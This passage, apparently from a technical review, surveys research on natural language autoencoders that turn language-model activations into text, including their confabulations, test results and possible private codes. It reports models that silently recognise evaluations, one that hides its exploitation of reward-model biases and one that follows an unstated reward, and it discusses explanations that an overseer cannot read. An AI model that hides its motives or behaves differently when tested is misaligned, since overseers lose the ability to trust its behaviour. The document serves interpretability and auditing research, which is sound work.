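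or, in practice, minus the logarithm of the error. For the open models, the researchers sampled a group of explanations for each activation and made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

Nothing in this reward requires readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text even though FVE increased. The full training objective therefore subtracts a penalty,

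β · D_KL(AV ‖ AV_init),

where AV is the current verbalizer, AV_init is the warm-started one and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[AV(z | h) / AV_init(z | h)] over the explanations that the current verbalizer writes. Wording that was very unlikely after the warm start is therefore expensive.

FVE grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

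### What passes through the text

The reconstructor sees neither the activation nor the original text, so anything specific to one activation has to pass through the words. Rate-distortion theory gives an idea of how many bits this takes. The hardest case for an activation with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, is a normal distribution with equal variance in 4,096 independent directions. Leaving a fraction D of the variance unexplained then takes

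(4,096 / 2) · log₂(1/D) bits,

or about 3,560 bits for an FVE of 0.7. An explanation of 500 tokens would have to carry about 7 bits per token, which is probably more than readable English does. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they need fewer bits.

Some of the rebuilt content may come from the reconstructor's own knowledge. Given the words "Joseon dynasty", it can add what its weights associate with Korea and royal courts, even if the explanation doesn't mention those associations. FVE therefore measures the explanation and the reconstructor together.

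Copying the text can also raise FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations quote whole sentences, although an explanation of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how much copying alone could raise FVE with Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Much of a score between 0.6 and 0.8 could therefore come from information that anyone with the text already has.

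An FVE of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is unexplained, not that the explanation omits 30% of the facts. Suppose 30% of the variance in the loan model's activations reflects the layout of the form and 1% reflects whether the model treats the application as fraudulent, each along its own directions. An explanation that omits only the layout can reach 0.7, and one that omits only the suspected fraud can reach 0.99. The bank would prefer the first explanation despite its lower score. Some of the unexplained variance might also correspond to things the explanation does describe, if the reconstructor failed to convert the words into the right vector.

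Some information also has no effect on the reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the best achievable reward for an explanation depends only on the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose suspicion of fraud moves the loan model's activation one way, confidence in the applicant's honesty moves it equally far the other way, and the two are equally common. Explaining only that the model has a firm view, without specifying which, doesn't change the average, so it earns no reward.

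### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to test whether the explanations became more informative during training. In each task, they could anticipate what an activation contained, and a grader had to work out the answer from the explanations. The grader had to classify the text in one task and pick its true continuation in another. A third task used transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked either the right option every time or a wrong option every time, and the grader had to determine which.

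The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scores on all five tasks improved with training. Lek and colleagues report accuracies of about 78–86% for classification and 93–98% for continuations. But the gains over the warm start, the stage that imitated Claude's summaries, were sometimes small. Classification accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of it came from the warm start. More training can also lower some scores. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on Qwen3-8B, every score improved over the first 100 steps, but the scores for describing how the model solved a maths problem and for dating old prose later declined while reconstruction kept improving.

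Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five tasks. The scores therefore can't show that the activation supplied anything the text didn't, though they are useful for comparing checkpoints of one NLA. FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but the best results on four of the five tasks.

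A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together might develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. The researchers tested for this by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. Removing contradictions reduced FVE substantially, perhaps because contradictory guesses help the reconstructor. If an explanation mentions two possible kings, the reconstructor can limit the squared error by placing its vector between them, but a human reader learns that at least one of the names is wrong.

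### True themes and invented details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

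For example, the researchers counted as false the NLA's claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". But the paper's appendix includes part of what seems to be the same passage, which cites the "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", the English name of that work. Missed translations inflate the measured error rate, though probably not enough to account for three-quarters of the details.

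The researchers looked for signs that could help a reader decide which claims to trust:

- **Repetition.** They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims from the final token that also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be true.
- **Effect on reconstruction.** Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to settle individual cases.

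The second result explains why the reward does little to remove confabulations. An explanation that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right vector, so a false but related claim can get a higher reward than no claim. In line with this, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

These checks all cover claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An engineer would more often want to verify a claim about what the model is planning or has concluded, and there is no text to compare such a claim with.

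### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim by intervening in the model. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet that begins, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the model hadn't written any of the second line yet, but the NLA's explanation of the activation there repeatedly mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The explanation also mentioned a white jacket and other details that weren't in the prompt.

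On its own, this explanation is weak evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. A verbalizer that had recovered only "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation might infer "rabbit", just as a reader might.

The researchers therefore edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

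Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original).

They then ran the model on the original prompt and added this direction to its activation at the line break, a technique called steering:

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

At steering strengths (α) of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", about equally often. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

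This check adds evidence that reconstruction can't provide, because a reconstructor could rebuild an activation perfectly from a description of content that the model never uses. Here, changing the explanation's words changed the output predictably, so the direction that the reconstructor associates with those words does affect what the model writes. But the edited explanation contained both "mouse" and "house", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector might promote those words in any context, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

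Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research located the planning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may read a layer that matters less for the rhyme.

A second experiment avoided the problem of putting the answer in the edit. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations of its activations did, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and steered with the resulting vector at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers much more often than a random vector did. The edit contained no odd number for the vector to promote, so this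 result is better evidence that the explanation had described something the model was using. However, the behaviour itself depends on the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unverbalized evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this unverbalized evaluation awareness.

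Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers couldn't compare such explanations with the truth. They changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the explanations changed in the expected direction. For each transcript, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses, and they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50 explanations.

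The researchers first compared tests with real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of being tested in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Of the 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. In the second comparison, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. In the third, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, and awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several differences were within noise.

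Using 50 explanations per transcript, like Patchscopes' 32 attempts per question, makes a chance hit more likely. If only 0.6% of the explanations for some kind of text gave independent false alarms, 26% of the transcripts would count as aware. The low rate for Claude.ai conversations shows that false alarms are rare on ordinary text, but they could be more common on text that looks like a benchmark.

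A verbalizer might also recognise a benchmark from its format and add the conclusion that this is a test. The realism edits can't rule this out, because they remove the same cues for the verbalizer as for the explained model. Steering is somewhat stronger evidence, because it shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it to the activations, but it doesn't show that the idea was there before.

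Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's belief, and they recommend using it to compare conditions. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because few of the 50 tokens were near the passage where the model mentioned its suspicion.

### Finding a hidden motive

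NLAs have been most useful to the researchers for suggesting hypotheses that they could then test by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

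They also measured how much an NLA helps in a controlled audit. The explained model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases.

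Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA had been trained only on generic text. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found the phrase "known reward model biases", or something similar, in the explanations.

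However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the explained model, so its weights also contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. It could have extracted only the chocolate habit from the activation and added the connection to reward models from its own weights. The auditor would still have found the right answer, but the result wouldn't show that the activation contained the connection. NLAs trained at a later layer started from the same weights and didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activation contributed something. Running the successful verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test.

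The size of the benefit also depends on the scoring and on what other tools the agents have. The researchers told the grader to credit evidence from model internals because they thought the earlier rubric undervalued it. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found.

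### Limits of the method

An NLA doesn't show which part of an activation led to a claim in its explanation. Its verbalizer, like an Activation Oracle, can also draw inferences that the explained model never drew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation has less opportunity to do this than a model that rereads the whole conversation, but they haven't tested this.

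Some information may not be expressible in words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if a simpler tool such as a probe could detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find such a trigger. They also expect that much longer training would produce the private code that their tests haven't yet found.

Each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so explaining the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, which are common in audits of new models. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and may miss the ones that matter.

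## What a good reconstruction score leaves unchecked

An auditor who reads NLA explanations at a few chosen tokens can't decide whether to believe them from a high reconstruction score alone. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of an explanation with two clauses. The first lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", on which a state is active, and the second says that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first clause identifies the activation, because it gives the reconstructor enough to find the right region of activation space. The second characterizes the activation, that is, it describes what the activation does. Deleting the second clause may leave the rebuilt vector unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only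 to the extent that the new words move the vector.

An intervention can test the second clause. Šekrst and Geld describe earlier research in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The claim that the model reaches "Austin" through Texas predicts this result. The phrase "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas equally well but doesn't predict the result. Both descriptions would still get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from them.

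This argument shows that the score can miss a false claim, but not how often it does. Some claims do affect the reconstruction, as when changing "rabbit" to "mouse" produced a vector that changed the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that such words improve the score by moving the vector, whether or not they describe the vector's role correctly. They propose listing identifying and characterizing claims separately, and marking characterizing claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. Because their suggested test edits a clause and steers the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, it has the same weakness as the rhyming experiment.

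### A lineup of rival descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures the gap by comparing two tasks. Identification is telling which activation an explanation describes, and discrimination is telling a true description of one activation from a false one. Training rewards only identification, because the loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation and does not test whether the explanation rules out a competing description.

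The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from each of 40 real chatbot conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor, AR, stood in for a human reader. It scored a candidate description c by how closely the vector rebuilt from c matched the real activation h:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h).

The identification test compared each conversation's explanation with eight explanations of other conversations' activations. The conversation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons. For the discrimination test, another language model rewrote each explanation to falsify one, two or four claims while leaving 96–98% of the words unchanged. In one case it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model then checked whether the meaning had changed, and rewrites that failed this check were excluded. The original explanation beat rewrites with one false claim 60% of the time, with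 a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, where chance is 50%. Across the three kinds of rewrite, it won between 56% and 64% of the time.

The small size of the edits doesn't explain this result, because the score has no randomness and even a tiny drop for every false claim would have given the original a perfect record. The direction of the change matters more. A one-word edit moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to its existing 22-degree error, so its distance from the real activation hardly changed. Almost any two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this is roughly what we would expect if the reconstruction didn't depend on whether the claims were true. On average, replacing one claim with a false one increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

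However, the experiment assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model were not supported by the source text. If "trademark" was already wrong, "copyright" is no less accurate, so even a perfect judge of truth would have to guess. The near-chance result may therefore be partly due to a lack of true claims. A better test would include only claims that the conversation confirms.

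Denamganaï treats the reconstructor as an upper bound on what a human could learn from the explanation, because it trained with the verbalizer and has access to the real activation. But a small probe on the same reconstructor's output told original explanations from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine. The cosine evidently discards information, and a better reader might also do better against the false rivals. There are also signs that the score weakly favors true explanations. The original won only 48–51% of comparisons with copies in which a program had swapped one word, although the 95% interval for the one-claim rivals, 47% to 73%, includes those figures.

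### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asks how much each claim contributes to the reconstruction. The audit covers 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA's explanations of web text. It first rescales the reconstruction's cosine similarity so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If r(z) is this score for explanation z, the contribution of claim c is

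Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed to a false alternative).

A claim c is grounded if Δ(c) exceeds a threshold. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of their specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The figure was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

This works only if the edits are precise. One judge model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote the surrounding text. This inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The final audit used a model whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

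The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction isn't very sensitive to single claims. In a control with a topic that the activation did encode, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it detected specific grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%. Repetition could also hide some grounded claims. If an explanation mentions trademark law in three places and only one is changed, the reconstructor can still use the other two.

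Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words left 4%. These results show that the reconstructor responds to meaning more than to exact wording, but they don't separate gist from specific facts, since masking content words removes both. The claim-by-claim edits are better evidence for that distinction.

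Dingeto trained the verbalizer directly for grounding by rewarding clauses that affected the reconstruction. The reward increased, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit didn't. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Facts missing from the activation

A claim can be ungrounded because the activation doesn't contain the fact. Dingeto trained linear probes on single activations from the Qwen model. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probes scored about 6 for specific facts and 18 for gist. Averaging the activations from many positions raised the score for gist to about 50.

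A transformer doesn't need to store every fact in every activation. When the loan model uses the applicant's country, its attention can retrieve it from an earlier token, so the last token's activation may not contain it. If an NLA reads only that activation and the country is missing, its verbalizer will probably invent one, because it has learned to write specific explanations.

A linear probe can miss facts that are present, and the model's own output layer did find some of them. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and checked whether the output layer ranked that token in its top 50. It did so for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% at layer 27, near the end of the network. Reading a later layer would therefore recover a few facts but not most of them. Bazzani and Mossing have since extended NLAs to use several layers and positions,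 and report that this reduces the number of false claims.

### False words that the reconstructor understands

Natural text makes it hard to know what an activation contains, so Dingeto also trained small transformers on invented stories. Each story fills five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation under study comes between the object and the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. A second set of stories, about a marketplace, has a similar structure.

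In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the NLA's explanation, she was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint, yet its reconstruction score was 0.94. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, although "market" was already wrong, and replacing "mirror" had a similar effect. Dingeto uses the term "co-adapted private code" for false wording that the reconstructor depends on.

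Codes can develop because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer always writes "market" when the story takes place in a forest, the reconstructor learns to turn "market" into the forest vector, and the score is as high as if the word were true. Twelve words can be paired with twelve places in 12! (about 479 million) ways, all of which allow equally good reconstruction, but only one pairing is true. The warm start makes the true pairing more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

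A word can even carry information about a different slot. Changing "paint" reduced the score by 0.14, although the activation came before the activity and couldn't contain it. The reconstructor must therefore have used the word to infer something else.

All five ordinary training runs produced codes. To check that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with another that had never seen the pair's explanations. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading explanations.

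It is less clear whether NLAs for real language models have such codes. Denamganaï found that when an outside model reworded the Qwen explanations, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's reconstruction. This is evidence against a code in the choice of words. But a code that uses false meanings could pass this test, because a paraphrase would turn "market" into something like "bazaar", which is just as false and which the reconstructor might interpret in the same way.

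An independent evaluator would be more likely to detect a code of this kind. Denamganaï cites a related result by Audrey Anurin, who gave one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor. Quality fell by an amount equal to about 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private codes could explain some of that loss, but so could differences between the two models.

A separate problem in the marketplace stories is that the verbalizer can fail to report a fact that the activation contains. Probes read some slots with 55–72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Reading more layers or positions wouldn't solve this, since the information is already in the activation that the verbalizer receives.

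### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto tries to solve both problems by changing the explained model. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds linear classifiers, called heads, that read an activation during training and predict chosen facts, such as the place in a story. The model and the heads together minimise

L = L_LM + w · L_heads,

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_heads is the heads' prediction error and w sets its weight. Because the second term also trains the explained model, the model learns to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear reader can extract. The correct answers come from the text. An earlier attempt had instead trained the model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions, and this erased facts that probes had been able to read.

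On the invented stories, RECAP worked almost perfectly. Newly trained probes that had played no part in the model's training read the chosen facts with 100% accuracy, and a newly trained NLA stated them correctly nearly every time. No private codes appeared in five runs. The model's text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). But the NLA still made up the activities and endings. In one test, 706 of its 800 claims about them were false, about as many as random guessing among eight options would produce.

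The method transferred only partly to Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. For this model, the chosen facts were whether particular words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a passage with the word above one without it.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP with 64 chosen words |
|---|---|---|
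| Probe AUC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the NLA's stated words that were correct | 6% | 44% |
| Share of the words present that the NLA stated | 7% | 29% |

More than half the words the NLA stated were still wrong. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer left out or distorted facts in the activation. Dingeto tried a larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes, but none closed the gap. False words that the reconstructor relied on also remained common.

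For 64 words, RECAP increased the loss by about 0.010 nats per token (1% in perplexity), which is within the margin of error of zero. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats (15–22% in perplexity). The benefit fades if fine-tuning continues without the heads. The probes' AUC fell to 0.83–0.85 after 250 steps and to 0.79–0.81, almost the ordinary level, after 2,000. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit.

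RECAP requires an engineer to choose the facts in advance, and applying it to a model that has already been trained requires further training. Someone with the text could have looked up every fact in these experiments, so the results don't show whether RECAP is useful for facts that only the model's internals reveal. RECAP also doesn't establish that the model uses the facts it stores. When Dingeto patched the activation that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. The bank could train its loan model to keep the applicant's country readable, but finding the country in the model's activations wouldn't show that it had influenced a refusal.

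### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

Explanations can be informative even when most of their specific claims are wrong. Lek and colleagues measured these properties separately with three judges, all run on the same language model but given different information:

- The utility judge sees only the explanation and answers questions about the text or the explained model's behaviour.
- The source-support judge sees the explanation and the source text, and checks each claim against the text.
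- The writing judge sees only the explanation and counts defects such as unclear sentences, contradictions and repetition.

Assertion risk is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. It ranged from 76% for Gemma-3-27B to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B across the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and these claims took up 55–75% of the explanations' tokens. Yet the utility judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Knowing the topic and style was probably enough to make most of those choices.

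A harder test uses pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent Alice one, an explanation that mentions only the loan doesn't help the judge decide who lent the book. Without an explanation, the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 50%. With the right explanation, this typically rose to 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% later in training. With the other text's explanation, it fell to 22–32% after the warm start and 8–20% later. Training therefore made the explanations more specific to their own texts.

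Confabulation increased as reconstruction improved when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models. They combined assertion risk and writing defects into one index, which rose during training along with the fraction of variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that both increase during training will be correlated, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction caused the confabulation. The increase conflicts with the roughly constant rate of false claims that Anthropic's researchers had found for Opus 4.6, perhaps because the models and the judges were different. These measurements come from preprints and drafts from the second half of 2026, and other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments.

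Another experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't require plausible claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that was warm-started on deliberately implausible statements. Although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA. Denamganaï reports that it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one.

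A claim that the source text doesn't support can still be true of the model. If the loan model has inferred from a name that an applicant is Pakistani, an explanation that reports this inference will count as unsupported because the form doesn't mention it. Conversely, an explanation that lists only facts from the form can have an assertion risk of zero and still leave out the reason for the refusal, or give the wrong one. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from the score because the source text can't show whether they're true.

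### Why squared error rewards only the average

As the fraud example in the discussion of NLA training illustrated, an informative claim can earn no reward if it leaves the average of the matching activations unchanged. The proof by Lek and colleagues takes only a few steps. Let H be an activation of length 1 and let u be the reconstructor's prediction, also of length 1. Then

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2H·u = 2 − 2H·u.

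Many activations may fit the same explanation z. Let μ(z) be their average. Averaging the error over them gives

average error = 2 − 2μ(z)·u.

The best prediction points in the same direction as μ(z), which makes the product μ(z)·u equal to the length of μ(z). The smallest possible error is therefore

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

Nothing else about the set of matching activations affects this result, including how many there are or how they are arranged.

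Suppose four equally likely activations lie in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. Without an explanation, their average is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" excludes up and down, but right and left still average to zero, so the error is still 2. The explanation "right or up" also excludes two of the four, but the remaining two average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, and the error falls to 0.59. Both explanations provide one bit of information, but the first receives no reward while the second receives a large one.

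Exact cancellation of this kind is probably rare among real activations. The more general problem is that the reward depends on how far an explanation moves the average, which may have little to do with how much a reader learns from the explanation.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward the missing information. Its reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out which part is noise. If x is the activation after a fixed rescaling and ε is random Gaussian noise, the noisy copy is

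x_t = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1.

When b is close to 1, the copy is almost pure noise, and when b is close to 0, it is almost the original. The verbalizer's reward is the negative of the reconstructor's error in estimating the noise, added up over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8.

Here ε̂ is the estimated noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) measures how strong the signal is compared with the noise.

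In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right, to (1, 0), and noise has moved it to about (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling. At the noise level Lek and colleagues use as an illustration, right has a probability of 51% and up has 44%. The best estimate of the activation lies between the two, at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.008. Over the whole range of noise levels, the explanation increases the average reward by about log 2 nats, or one bit, which is the amount of information it provides.

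Flow-NLA still rewards an explanation for the information it carries, whether or not its words are true. If the explainer always wrote "vertical" for horizontal and the reconstructor learned this code, the explainer would earn the same reward as for writing the correct word. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still reward unsupported wording, so they had to test experimentally whether it reduces confabulation.

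The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs retrained using the standard method, and with Anthropic's released versions where these exist. Classification accuracy is the utility judge's average accuracy over twelve tasks, such as identifying the topic or tense of the source text.

| Explained model | Method | Classification accuracy | Assertion risk | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
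| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

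Flow-NLA reduced assertion risk by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with the retrained NLAs, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. It was slightly better at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification for Gemma, and slightly worse for the other two models. Most of the reduction in risk came from avoiding the increase that normally follows the warm start, and at least 61% of the claims were still unsupported by the source text.

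The new reward may not account for the whole improvement. The released and retrained NLAs for Qwen used nearly the same method, yet their assertion risks differed by 9 points, so details such as the warm-start summaries can matter almost as much as the choice of reward. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent versions, while the standard method uses only the latest version. Researchers could isolate the reward's effect by retraining a standard NLA from the same summaries and scoring its explanations with the same kind of running average.

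## Predicting the effect of prompt edits as a test of explanations

An explainer might claim that the loan model refused an applicant because of her foreign-sounding name. An engineer can't confirm this from the application form alone, but can test it by changing the name and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?*, by four researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses many checks of this kind to test explanation methods. The explanation target is whether an edit to a prompt changes the explained model's behaviour. The test cases come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline run mostly by language models.

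### How CHIVE builds its questions

1. **Sample.** The explained model answers each prompt 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve system prompts or tools.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
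3. **Investigate.** Opus proposes causes and tests them with about 10–15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the explained model writes 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question about each one. The effect of the edit is the change in the share of "yes" answers.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. The researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

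Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims, each stating that one edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. With 30 responses before and after the edit, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so a claim about an edit with no effect would almost never be labelled true. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an experiment that Opus chose to run. Sonnet describes the edits without access to their outcomes, which keeps the wording from revealing the label.

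Further filters remove claims with a vague mechanism, effects that a second agent couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma-3-27B, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering. For Qwen3-8B, 1,497 of 4,041 claims remained.

### A worked example

One prompt asks Gemma to explain an animation script that contains the function

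randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min,

where random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The table shows some of the edits that Opus tried, with the label that each would receive under the thresholds above.

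| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | True |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | Discarded |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | Discarded |
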